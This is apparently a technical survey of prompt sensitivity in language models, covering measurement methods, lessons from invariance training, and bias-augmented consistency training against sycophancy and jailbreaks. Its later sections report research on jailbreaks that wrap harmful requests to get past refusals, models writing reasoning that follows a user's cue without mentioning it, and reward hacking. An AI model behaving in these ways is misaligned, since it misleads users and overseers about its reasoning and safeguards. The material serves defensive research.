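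Yes-or-no questions provide further evidence of real sensitivity because the answers are easy to score. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (2026) found that many models said "Yes" more often when the question contained a phrase used to seek agreement.

The scoring dispute is partly about what counts as an acceptable answer. A judge that ignores format measures whether the model knows the answer, while a strict parser measures whether a program can use the response. Both should be recorded, because training could improve one and damage the other. The judge and its instructions should also stay fixed, since judges can themselves be sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) investigates this problem.

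### From answers to probabilities

KL divergence would detect the change in the earlier example, where the probability of A fell from 0.7 to 0.5 and that of B rose from 0.1 to 0.3. The scores above would miss it because the top answer stayed the same. For longer answers, a developer can append the same answer text to both prompts and compare the model's distributions at each position. If the model instead generated a separate answer to each prompt, the two texts would soon differ, and later positions would no longer be comparable.

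Liu and Chu track only the log probability of one token, usually the letter of the correct answer. In the example, it changes by 0.34. The measure is simple, but it doesn't show that the probability of B has tripled.

### Deriving the bound on the change in probability

Liu and Chu derive their bound from a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line. Let $f(h) = \log p(y \mid h)$ be the log probability of token $y$ given hidden state $h$. With $h_0$ and $h_1$ as the states for two variants and $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$,

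$$f(h_1) - f(h_0) = \nabla f(h_0) \cdot \Delta h + \text{remainder}$$

They drop the remainder. The dot product equals the two lengths multiplied together and then by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. A cosine is never larger than 1 in size, so

$$|\Delta \log p(y)| \approx |\nabla f(h_0) \cdot \Delta h| \le \lVert \nabla f(h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

Suppose the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5. A move of (3, 4) has length 5, so the bound is 2.5. The first-order change is also 2.5, enough to multiply the probability by 12. A move of (4, −3) has the same length and therefore the same bound, but its dot product with the gradient is zero, so the probability doesn't change. In a space with 3,000 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically around 0.02, so the bound could be about 50 times the real change.

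They calculated the bound at each layer of 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, MMLU and OpenBookQA) into the 12 templates from *ProSA*. They also used 500 open-ended instructions from the Alpaca dataset. For these, $y$ was the last token of the reference response, so the results cover very little of a written answer.

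The bound rose with depth in every model. The hidden-state distance generally rose too, but it dropped suddenly in some layers of the GPT-2 and Pythia models. Typing errors usually produced the largest distances, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, then paraphrases. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also had a higher PSS, though each family contains only two or three models.

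Liu and Chu also found that in nine of the models, the template explained more of the variation in logits than the question did. Some of the template's effect is probably reasonable. Several templates end with "Answer:", which is naturally followed by a letter, while others end with the last option, which could just as naturally be followed by a new sentence.

### Do variants really drift apart?

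Liu and Chu conclude from the growing distance that language models disperse prompts with the same meaning, whereas an image classifier they trained clusters images of the same class. But they scaled the image features to length 1 before comparing them and evidently did not do this for the language models, because they report a distance of about 70, and two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart.

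Hidden states get longer with depth. If each layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the expected squared length after $L$ layers is $L$, as *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that length grows by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base, and *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that it often grows by several orders of magnitude from the embeddings to the last layers. A distance of 70 between two hidden states corresponds to a cosine of 0.9 if both have length 157, but to a cosine of 0 if both have length 49.5. Each layer takes a normalised copy of the residual stream as input, as *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) explains, so distance relative to the length of the hidden states matters more than raw distance.

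The bound is better evidence than the distance because it largely cancels this growth. If hidden states double in length and the rest of the network uses only normalised copies, the distance doubles, the gradient halves and their product stays the same. This scaling may also explain why the gradient jumped in the layers where the distance suddenly dropped.

A rising bound still doesn't show that the model pushes variants apart. The difference in log probability between two prompts is the same whichever layer is used to compute the bound. In a Llama model, two prompts that end in "Answer:" have the same embedding at the last token, so the formula gives a bound of zero there even if the model answers them differently. The formula leaves out the earlier tokens, where the prompts differ. Attention carries those differences to the last token layer by layer, so some growth in distance is expected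 as the model processes the prompt. This is probably also why overwriting the hidden state at one layer in Liu and Chu's experiment reduced the sensitivity without removing it.

Studies that correct for scale find a different pattern. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) compared English sentences with their paraphrases in the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. They averaged the hidden states of the last three tokens and tested whether sentences that were close neighbours in their original wording were still neighbours when paraphrased. The similarity was low in early layers and high in central ones, and it clearly fell again only at the last layer. Results were broadly similar in two smaller models.

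This counts against a general tendency to disperse paraphrases, but both results could be right. A template could move all questions by roughly the same vector, and raw distance would register that shift while the neighbour measure would not. *Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) offers weaker support for convergence. It found fairly high cosine similarity in the final layers between different versions of a reasoning problem, but only examined pairs that the model answered correctly both times.

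For each layer, a developer should report two scale-free numbers: the cosine similarity between the two variants' hidden states, and the distance between them divided by the average length of the two vectors. Both need a baseline from different questions in the same template, because unrelated prompts can also have similar hidden states. Reporting that two variants are half as far apart as two unrelated questions is more useful than reporting a distance of 70.

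### How far a linear approximation can be trusted

Research on activation patching has tested the same approximation. In activation patching, researchers replace a hidden state in one run of a model with the state from another run and measure how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change from the gradient, to avoid running the model again for every replacement. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of the estimate as

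$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta h^{\top} H\, \Delta h + \text{smaller terms}$$

where $H$, the Hessian, describes how the gradient itself changes. When the distance doubles, the estimate doubles but the main error term quadruples, so the approximation is least reliable for variants that are far apart. Most of the error comes from nonlinear steps in later layers, and the curvature at the replaced component is almost useless for predicting it.

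The accuracy of these estimates varies widely. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that estimates for connections between model components explained 27% of the variation in the real effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), the correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.95 in one robot-control model and 0.09 in another. These experiments didn't use Liu and Chu's templates, so they don't show how large the error is for those templates. Liu and Chu acknowledge the limitation and plan to add second-order terms.

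Zhang and Wang's reliability score is a way to check. It divides the main error term by the size of the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\Delta h^{\top} H\, \Delta h|}{2\,|\nabla f \cdot \Delta h|}$$

A value far below 1 suggests the linear estimate is sound, and a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. The calculation takes about three times as much compute as an ordinary gradient, so a developer could run it on a sample of prompt pairs at each layer before relying on the bound.

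## What earlier invariance training in machine learning teaches

Once a developer can measure the distance between two variants, the obvious next step is to train the model to reduce it. Researchers did this with image and text classifiers years before anyone tried it on large language models. Most of their accuracy figures are now only of historical interest, because the networks were small and chose from a fixed list of labels. But the theorems from this work still apply wherever their assumptions hold, and they show how training for invariance can destroy information a model needs.

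### Consistency training with few labels

Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, used consistency training to make up for a shortage of labelled examples. Their loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{labelled}}) + \lambda\, \text{CE}\big(p_{\tilde\theta}(\cdot \mid x),\; p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

The first term is the usual penalty for giving the correct label $y$ a low probability. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions for an unlabelled text $x$ and for its paraphrase $x'$. The tilde marks the side that a stop-gradient holds fixed. The paraphrases came from translating each text from English into French and back.

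In one test, BERT, an early transformer already adapted to unlabelled reviews, was trained to sort film reviews into positive and negative with only 20 labelled reviews. Adding the consistency loss cut the error rate from 6.5% to 4.2%, slightly below the 4.5% that a large BERT model reached with 25,000 labelled reviews. When the task was to predict a rating from one to five stars, the error rate fell only from 32.4% to 32.1%.

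One explanation treats each text as a point and connects two texts if one could be a paraphrase of the other. One labelled text then determines the label of every text connected to it, directly or through a chain of paraphrases. If all reviews formed two connected groups of equal size and 20 reviews were labelled, a new review would have about a one in a million chance of falling into a group with no labels. With 100 equal groups, the chance would be 82%. Varied paraphrases help because they join small groups into larger ones.

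The argument holds only if every paraphrase keeps the label, because one faulty link joins two groups that should have different labels. An ambiguous variant, such as the earlier "When is the club closing?", can do this even if the developer checks it against each reference prompt, because it is a plausible rewording of two different questions.

### Why a matching loss can erase everything

The labelled examples also stop the model from making the same prediction for every text. Without them, a loss that only asks the representations $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ of two variants to match has a trivial solution:

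$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert^2$$

If $f$ gives the same vector for every input, the model is perfectly consistent and the loss is zero, its minimum, but its vectors no longer distinguish one question from another. This is called representational collapse.

A simple case shows how training gets there. Let $f(x) = Wx$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights. Then

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{tr}(W \Sigma W^\top), \qquad \nabla_W \mathcal{L} = 2W\Sigma, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[(x-x')(x-x')^\top\big]$$

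If the differences between variants are uncorrelated across coordinates, $\Sigma$ is diagonal. Each training step of size $\eta$ then multiplies the weights on coordinate $j$ by $1 - 2\eta\lambda_j$, where $\lambda_j$ is the average squared difference between variants in that coordinate.

Suppose one coordinate records tone, with $\lambda = 1$, and another records topic, with $\lambda = 0.1$ because paraphrasing disturbs it slightly. At a step size of 0.05, the tone weights shrink by 10% per step and the topic weights by 1%. After 50 steps, the tone weights are at 0.5% of their original size and the topic weights at 61%. After 500 steps, the topic weights have also fallen below 1%. The weights on a coordinate avoid this shrinkage only if paraphrasing never disturbs the information it records.

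In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, Chen and He (2020) trained a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same photograph, with a loss whose minimum was −1. The network collapsed, quickly reaching −1 by producing the same output for every photograph. A classifier trained on its representations was 0.1% accurate, which is chance for 1,000 categories. Adding a stop-gradient, with no other change, raised accuracy to 67.7%.

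### Keeping different inputs apart

That network also contained a predictor, a small extra network trained to predict one of the two vectors from the other. When Chen and He removed the predictor and kept the stop-gradient, accuracy fell back to 0.1%. Each vector is the fixed target in one half of their loss and free to move in the other half. Suppose the two variants have the values 2 and 6. Without a stop-gradient, the squared difference has gradients of −8 and 8, so both values move toward 4. With the stop-gradient, the gradients are −4 and 4, so the values move in the same directions but more slowly.

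It is less clear why the predictor helps, and it doesn't always help. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) found that small networks trained on large datasets are likely to collapse despite such tricks. But in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026), a small classifier of handwritten digits kept the representations of different labels apart when trained with a stop-gradient and a shared projection network. Without the stop-gradient, the smallest distance between them shrank toward zero.

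Targets from a separate frozen model are safer because they don't move when the trained model changes. If the frozen model has the values 2 and 6 for two different questions, a collapsed model's best output is 4 for both, which still leaves an average squared error of 4. A model that gives different outputs for the two questions can reach zero. In general, the lowest average squared error a constant output can reach equals the variance of the targets. Fixed targets protect ACT in the same way, as long as they come from the original model.

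Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, add explicit penalties for collapse instead. For two batches $Z$ and $Z'$ of $d$-dimensional vectors, their loss is

$$\ell = \lambda\, s(Z,Z') + \mu\,[v(Z)+v(Z')] + \nu\,[c(Z)+c(Z')]$$

Here $s$ is the average squared distance between paired vectors, and the other terms are

$$v(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j \max\big(0,\, 1 - \sqrt{\text{Var}(z^j)+\epsilon}\big), \qquad c(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i\neq j} C(Z)_{ij}^2$$

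The variance term $v$ penalises any dimension whose standard deviation across the batch is below 1. Bardes and colleagues use the standard deviation rather than the variance because the gradient of the variance vanishes near collapse, when it is most needed.

Variance alone isn't enough. Four inputs with the vectors (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−1, −1) vary in both dimensions, but the second number only repeats the first. The term $c$ penalises this repetition by squaring the covariances, which are the off-diagonal entries of the matrix $C(Z)$. It would be zero for (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), where each input has a different vector. Barlow Twins, an earlier method, pushes the correlation between each dimension's values in the two variants toward 1 and the correlations between different dimensions toward 0.

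Contrastive training uses other inputs as negatives, which the model has to keep away from the matching pair. A common form of the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+} + \sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

where $s_+$ is the similarity between the two variants and $s_k$ is the similarity to the $k$-th negative. With seven negatives, a constant representation makes all eight similarities equal, and the loss is $\log 8$, or 2.08. If the variants are more similar to each other than to any negative by 5, it drops to 0.05. The choice of negatives matters, since an equivalent question used as a negative by mistake would be pushed away from its own variants.

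Bardes and colleagues reported ImageNet accuracies of 69.3% for a contrastive method, 71.3% for Chen and He's method, and 73.2% for both Barlow Twins and VICReg. These results are old and come from photographs, so the ranking is weak evidence about prompts, but they do show that several methods can avoid collapse.

### Matching whole distributions

Another way to remove the effect of wording is to train a model so that its representations of two collections of prompts have the same overall distribution. Many researchers have matched distributions this way in domain adaptation, where they have labels for examples from one source and want a model that also works on unlabelled examples from another.

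Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved that this forces errors when the two collections have different answer frequencies. For a task with two possible answers, let $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ be the error rates on the two collections. Their bound is

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\big)^2$$

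whenever the true answers $Y$ differ at least as much between the collections as the representations $Z$ do. The Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$ is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1.

For example, suppose the answer is "yes" for 900 of 1,000 formally worded questions but only 100 of 1,000 casually worded ones. If the representations have exactly the same distribution in both sets, the model must say "yes" equally often in each. If it says "yes" 500 times per set, it makes at least 400 errors in each. If it says "yes" 900 times per set, it could answer every formal question correctly but would get at least 800 casual ones wrong. However often it says "yes", the two error rates sum to at least 0.8. The theorem gives a lower bound of only 0.27 for this sum, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest possible.

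Aligning two collections of inputs can make it impossible to classify both accurately, even when the labels are equally frequent in each. In one counterexample, each collection is split evenly between two labels, and one simple rule classifies both perfectly. A transformation then maps one collection exactly onto the other, but with the labels reversed. Any classifier applied after the transformation that is right about a point in one collection is wrong about the matching point in the other, so its two error rates always sum to 1.

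Matching equivalent pairs avoids both failures. If a developer rewrites each formal question in casual language, the two collections have the same answer frequencies by construction, and the loss compares each question only with its own rewrite. This guarantee depends on the pairs being equivalent. When pairs are unavailable, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proposes matching the distributions separately for each answer.

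Zhao and colleagues also trained networks to recognise digits from one dataset and adapt to another. Accuracy on the new dataset rose within ten iterations and then slowly declined, even as training accuracy on the original kept improving. Training longer on the matching objective therefore did not reliably improve accuracy on the new dataset.

### When the answer changes but the representation doesn't

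A classifier that makes few errors on ordinary tests may still fail to respond to changes that should alter its answer. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier about as accurate as common networks of the time. They then found images of completely different objects for which the representation used for classification was the same, with identical scores for all 1,000 categories.

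They trace this to the training loss. Cross-entropy is low once the scores contain enough information to predict the label on the training data, so a network can achieve a low loss with a few highly predictive features and discard the rest. A language model could similarly learn to recognise a question from the words "team", "beat" and "Spain" and ignore the word order that separates "Which team beat Spain?" from "Which team did Spain beat?"

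Training an image classifier to be robust to small changes can make it more likely to miss changes that alter the correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) changed 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 so that people read it as a 5. Networks trained for robustness still classified it as a 3. On images where changing a few pixels had altered the label people gave, an ordinary network matched the new label 80% of the time and one robust network 47%. When every pixel could change, within a larger limit, the figures were 51% and 8%.

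A mathematical guarantee of stability did not help. One network was proven to classify at least 87% of test images correctly and to keep those predictions the same under any change below a set size. When a researcher edited 50 images by hand within that limit, the network's predictions matched people's labels only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that no change of that size could alter which digit an image showed.

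Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a distance that always puts inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, one could classify any new input by its nearest labelled neighbour. This strengthens the earlier case against defining equivalent prompts by a similarity threshold.

A network's output can be excessively invariant even if its internal states have not collapsed. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study of robust networks in which it was hard to find inputs with different labels but similar scores. A later layer can discard a distinction that earlier layers still record, so outputs and internal states need separate checks.

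### Invariant risk minimisation

A model can also rely on a feature that merely accompanies the answer in its training data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them and fails when a cow stands on a beach. If 80% of cow pictures from one country show pasture and 90% of those from another do, the difference is a sign that the background is an unreliable cue.

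Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) uses data from several environments to look for a representation $\Phi$ on which a single classifier $w$ is optimal in all of them. The distribution of the representations may differ between environments, but their relation to the answer must stay the same.

A numerical example from the paper makes the difference concrete. A cause $X_1$ produces an outcome $Y$, and $Y$ produces an effect $X_2$:

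$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1)$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from both variables gives $X_1$ a weight of $1/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.09 in the first environment and 0.05 in the second. The best weight for $X_1$ is 1 in both environments when it is the only predictor. IRM should therefore keep $X_1$ and drop $X_2$. A method that matches distributions would have trouble using $X_1$ because its spread differs between the environments.

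The ideal version of IRM is hard to compute because every candidate representation requires solving for the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty:

$$\sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi) \big\rVert^2$$

$R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. The penalty is zero when slightly rescaling the predictions would not change the loss in any environment.

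The practical penalty in invariant risk minimization is much weaker than the method's full requirement. For linear predictors, each environment contributes only one equation, so two environments and 1,000 features leave a set of solutions with at least 998 dimensions. Many of these solutions could depend on features that the developer wanted to exclude. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that the original paper's main guarantee applies only to linear models and sufficiently diverse environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also criticize the method. The method's aim is useful for prompts, but a low penalty across a handful of templates would be poor evidence that a model will handle a new one.

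### Counterfactual invariance

For a single prompt, the natural question is what the model would have answered if only the wording had been different. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define this formally. Let $Z$ be the property that should not matter and $X(z)$ the input that would have existed if $Z$ had been $z$. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

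$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$, except possibly on inputs that have zero probability.

Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each text, so researchers can't check invariance directly. Veitch and colleagues derive statistical patterns that an invariant predictor must satisfy, and the right pattern depends on how the data arose. Suppose a model predicts a film's star rating from a review, and the genre should not matter. The rating influences the text, so predictions should be independent of genre among films with the same rating. If 70% of comedies but only 40% of horror films have good ratings, an accurate model will predict good ratings more often for comedies. Forcing it to predict them equally often for both genres would cause errors, by the same counting argument as in the example of formal and casual questions.

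If the text influences the label instead, the correct pattern may be full independence. For example, a product review's text affects how many readers mark it as helpful. If the type of product influences both the review's tone and its helpful votes, a predictor that is invariant to tone must produce the same distribution of predictions for positive and negative reviews. The two patterns are generally incompatible, so a developer who assumes the wrong causal structure can discard useful information or fail to remove the unwanted influence. Even when a predictor shows the correct pattern, its individual predictions may not be invariant.

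This is easier with prompts, because a person or a language model can write the missing version of the text, and the loss can then compare $f(X(z))$ and $f(X(z'))$ directly. This works only if the rewrite changes nothing else that matters, such as how precisely the prompt specifies the task.

Veitch and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant predictor with the lowest loss in training is still the best invariant predictor on new data where only the misleading association has changed. This does not show that it beats every predictor that isn't invariant.

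### Applying these results to language models

The safest setup is to match individually checked pairs to targets from a frozen copy of the original model. The developer should also keep some ordinary training examples, since frozen targets preserve the original model's mistakes and can't correct them. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already distinguishes many questions, so total collapse is less likely than in a network trained from scratch. The model is more likely to lose a few distinctions that resemble changes of wording.

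Neither a falling loss nor the ratio of distances recommended earlier would necessarily reveal that danger. If training moves every hidden state halfway toward one common vector, the distances between variants and between unrelated questions both halve, so the ratio stays the same. The developer should therefore compare the distances between different questions before and after training. Some of these questions should have nearly identical wording but different answers, like the two about Spain, because unrelated questions are too easy to keep apart to be a good test or good contrastive negatives.

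VICReg's penalties need more adaptation. Bardes and colleagues trained on batches of 2,048 images with one vector per view, while a language model has a hidden state for every token at every layer. At a given token position, the hidden states from a batch of 32 prompts can vary in at most 31 independent directions, far too few to estimate the covariances among thousands of dimensions. The target standard deviation of 1 is also arbitrary for a model that is already trained, because its later layers depend on the existing scale of each dimension. Keeping each dimension's original standard deviation would probably disrupt the model less.

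Xie and colleagues' practice of ignoring uncertain examples may also transfer badly. On some image tasks, they applied the consistency loss only when the highest predicted probability exceeded 0.8, which reduces the risk of training on a wrong target. But prompt sensitivity seems concentrated in questions near the limit of a model's ability, so the same rule could exclude many of the questions that most need consistency training.

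## Training variants to reproduce the answer to a reference prompt

The simplest fixed target for a language model is text. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) uses the model's own answer to the reference prompt as the target, so it requires no access to hidden states and works with ordinary fine-tuning software.

### The procedure

1. Collect pairs of prompts, each with a reference prompt $x$ and a wrapped prompt $x'$ that adds a cue.
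2. Give the current model the reference prompt and save its answer $y$, including any reasoning.
3. Discard the pair if the answer is unusable, for instance because it breaks off halfway.
4. Fine-tune the model on the wrapped prompt, with the saved answer as the target.

The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x', y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)$$

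where $\theta_0$ are the weights before training and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. Because the target is saved text, training can't move it, so no separate stop-gradient is necessary.

The reference prompt is the earlier question about a train that covers 150 kilometres in 2 hours, which the model answers with "75". The wrapped prompt adds "I think it's 80." Suppose that on the wrapped prompt the model gives "80" a probability of 0.7 and "75" a probability of 0.2 (invented numbers, treating each answer as one token). With "75" as the target, the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the target. This gives −0.8 for "75" and 0.7 for "80", so a training step raises the score of "75" and lowers that of "80". When the probability of "75" reaches 0.95, the loss is 0.05.

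Africa and Mani's version compares whole distributions over next tokens, while a saved answer contains only one sampled token at each position. The two losses are the same when averaged over many answers sampled at a temperature of 1. In the earlier example, where the options had probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, sampling at a temperature of 0 would always give A as the target, and the loss would keep falling until A had a probability of 1 on the variant, so the model could end up more confident there than on the reference prompt.

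### The original experiment

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced BCT because, when a user suggested a wrong answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo often wrote reasoning that supported it without mentioning the suggestion. They tested nine types of cue but trained on only one, in which the user names an option as the likely answer. They used 64 paraphrases of this cue, written by GPT-4, and varied its position in the prompt.

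They chose the suggested option at random, so it was sometimes correct. If it had always been wrong, the model could have learned to avoid whatever the user suggested. They describe the method as fully unsupervised, but they also included a negated cue in which the user doubts the correct answer, and writing that cue requires an answer key.

The training data contained 10,000 prompts with answers, half of them with step-by-step reasoning, and 10,000 general instructions with GPT-3.5's own responses. A control model received the same kind of fine-tuning on its own answers, but without cues in the prompts. The test used 600 questions from four other benchmarks, and the cue always named a wrong option. Without a cue, the original model chose that option 12.5% of the time. Subtracting this baseline gives the biased reasoning rate:

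| Model | Chose the suggested wrong option | Biased reasoning rate | Accuracy with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.5% | 23% | 48.0% |
| Control | 29.0% | 16% | 50.2% |
| BCT | 15.6% | 3% | 59.0% |

BCT removed 86% of the trained cue's effect, averaged over eight training runs. The control produced about a third of that reduction, so most of it came from training with the cue present. BCT was less effective on cue types that were not in the training data.

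GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a more recent test gave more mixed results. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer with a single letter. On Gemma, BCT removed at least three quarters of the trained cue's effect, but the control achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction. On Llama, BCT was the weakest of the four methods compared, and the control made the model follow cues more often than before.

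Other studies applied consistency training to different threats or changed the training target. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used BCT on Google's Gemma and Gemini models against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, and jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text that gets past a model's refusals. Gautam and colleagues extended consistency training to further threats, including prompts that draw a model into a persona. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, replaced the saved answers with feedback on new ones. Neither Irpan and colleagues nor Han and colleagues report a control trained without cues. Given the results on Gemma, some of the gains they measured against untrained models may come from fine-tuning itself.

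### What to put in the training data

Training on targets without reasoning can still reduce biased reasoning. When Chua and colleagues trained a model on answers alone and tested it with reasoning, it chose the suggested wrong option 18.3% of the time, compared with 15.6% for the standard training mix. But if the model normally reasons before it answers, the targets should contain complete reasoning. Some of the answers that Han and colleagues collected from gpt-oss-20b hit the length limit and had no separate reasoning section. Training on them taught the model to skip its reasoning, and its performance collapsed. Removing the faulty examples cut the dataset from 14,222 pairs to 12,266.

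BCT seems to need few examples. Chua and colleagues also trained a model on 100,000 examples, of which only 2,000 were BCT examples, and it chose the suggested wrong option 17.2% of the time, nearly as good a result as with the half-and-half mix. The smaller share also reduced accuracy less on tasks that require a model to obey an odd instruction, such as repeating a text with its mistakes intact. Accuracy was 52.4% before training, 45.0% with the half-and-half mix and 49.9% with the 2% mix. The control scored 49.5%, so the 2% mix did no more harm than ordinary fine-tuning. The 2% run also contained nearly ten times as many general instructions, so these differences can't be attributed to the proportion alone.

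Gupta and colleagues also tried BCT with no general instructions. On Gemma, this version beat the other methods on cue types missing from the training data, though its accuracy on general knowledge fell slightly below the 55% they had predicted. It also used a learning rate ten times higher than their standard version and, unlike that version, computed the loss only on the answer, as in the formula above. Chua and colleagues could not limit the loss this way with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so their model also learned to predict the prompts, including the cues.

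A model can learn to ignore a cue in one part of the prompt and still follow it in another. Gupta and colleagues put every training cue before the question. BCT then worked much better on cues before the answer options than on cues after them. When the cue came at the very end of the prompt, Llama followed wrong suggestions more often than it had before training. Spreading the training cues over four positions made BCT effective at the end of the prompt in both models. But for cues at the front, it halved the reduction in how often Llama followed wrong suggestions, possibly because the 1,213 training questions left only about 300 for each position. Developers should vary the cue's position and will probably need more training examples to do so.

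### Which reference answers to discard

BCT copies bad behaviour as readily as good behaviour. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* tests seven consistency methods on 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. The methods generally suppressed reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but made sycophancy worse. A developer therefore has to check the model's answers to the reference prompts before using them as targets.

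For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept a pair only if the model refused the plain request and complied with the wrapped one. The first condition ensures that the target is acceptable, and the second concentrates training on pairs where the wrapping changes the model's behaviour. These filters left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model. But every target is a refusal, so a model that refused everything would also get a low loss. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless prompts with helpful answers would prevent this, but they left such examples out to compare the methods in isolation.

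It is less clear what to do with wrong answers to factual questions. If developers keep them as targets, they need no answer key, but training can teach the model to reject correct cues. In Gupta and colleagues' data, the cue named the correct option for 239 questions, and Gemma's own answer was wrong on 144 of these. They also tested a version that used an answer key to keep correct targets, replace wrong targets with the correct answer when the cue was right, and drop the remaining pairs. This version made the model less resistant to wrong cues than ordinary BCT did. That is weak evidence against discarding wrong answers, because the replacements also taught the model to agree with some cues.

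Discarding wrong targets is probably worthwhile when an answer key exists, even though it removes many of the most prompt-sensitive questions, as a confidence threshold does.

### Fresh and outdated targets

A developer could also reuse answers that an older model or a person wrote. Irpan and colleagues argue against this because the answers may follow guidelines that the developer has since changed ("specification staleness") or may be worse than what the current model can write ("capability staleness"). Answers sampled from the current model just before training avoid both problems, provided this model already follows the new guidelines.

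They tested only capability staleness. For sycophancy, the outdated targets were the answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for Chua and colleagues. Resistance is the percentage of questions on which the model did not choose the user's wrong suggestion, and the MMLU columns give accuracy on general knowledge:

| Model | Resistance before | Resistance, outdated targets | Resistance, fresh targets | MMLU before | MMLU, outdated targets | MMLU, fresh targets |
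|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.8 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 70.3 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 64.0 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 73.0 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 79.7 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 81.4 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 66.4 | 89.1 |

Fresh targets gave clearly better resistance than outdated ones in four models and tied in the fifth, and they gave higher MMLU accuracy in all five. Training on the outdated targets lowered Gemini's MMLU accuracy by 24 points. But those targets came from a weaker model made by another company, so a mismatch in style could explain part of the drop, as Irpan and colleagues note.

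For jailbreaks, the outdated targets came from the previous generation of Gemma or Gemini, and the results were mixed. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on one benchmark (ClearHarm) and the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered on another (WildJailbreak):

| Model | Attacks before | Attacks, outdated targets | Attacks, fresh targets | Harmless before | Harmless, outdated targets | Harmless, fresh targets |
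|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 | 3.9 | 33.7 | 98.1 | 81.9 | 92.4 |
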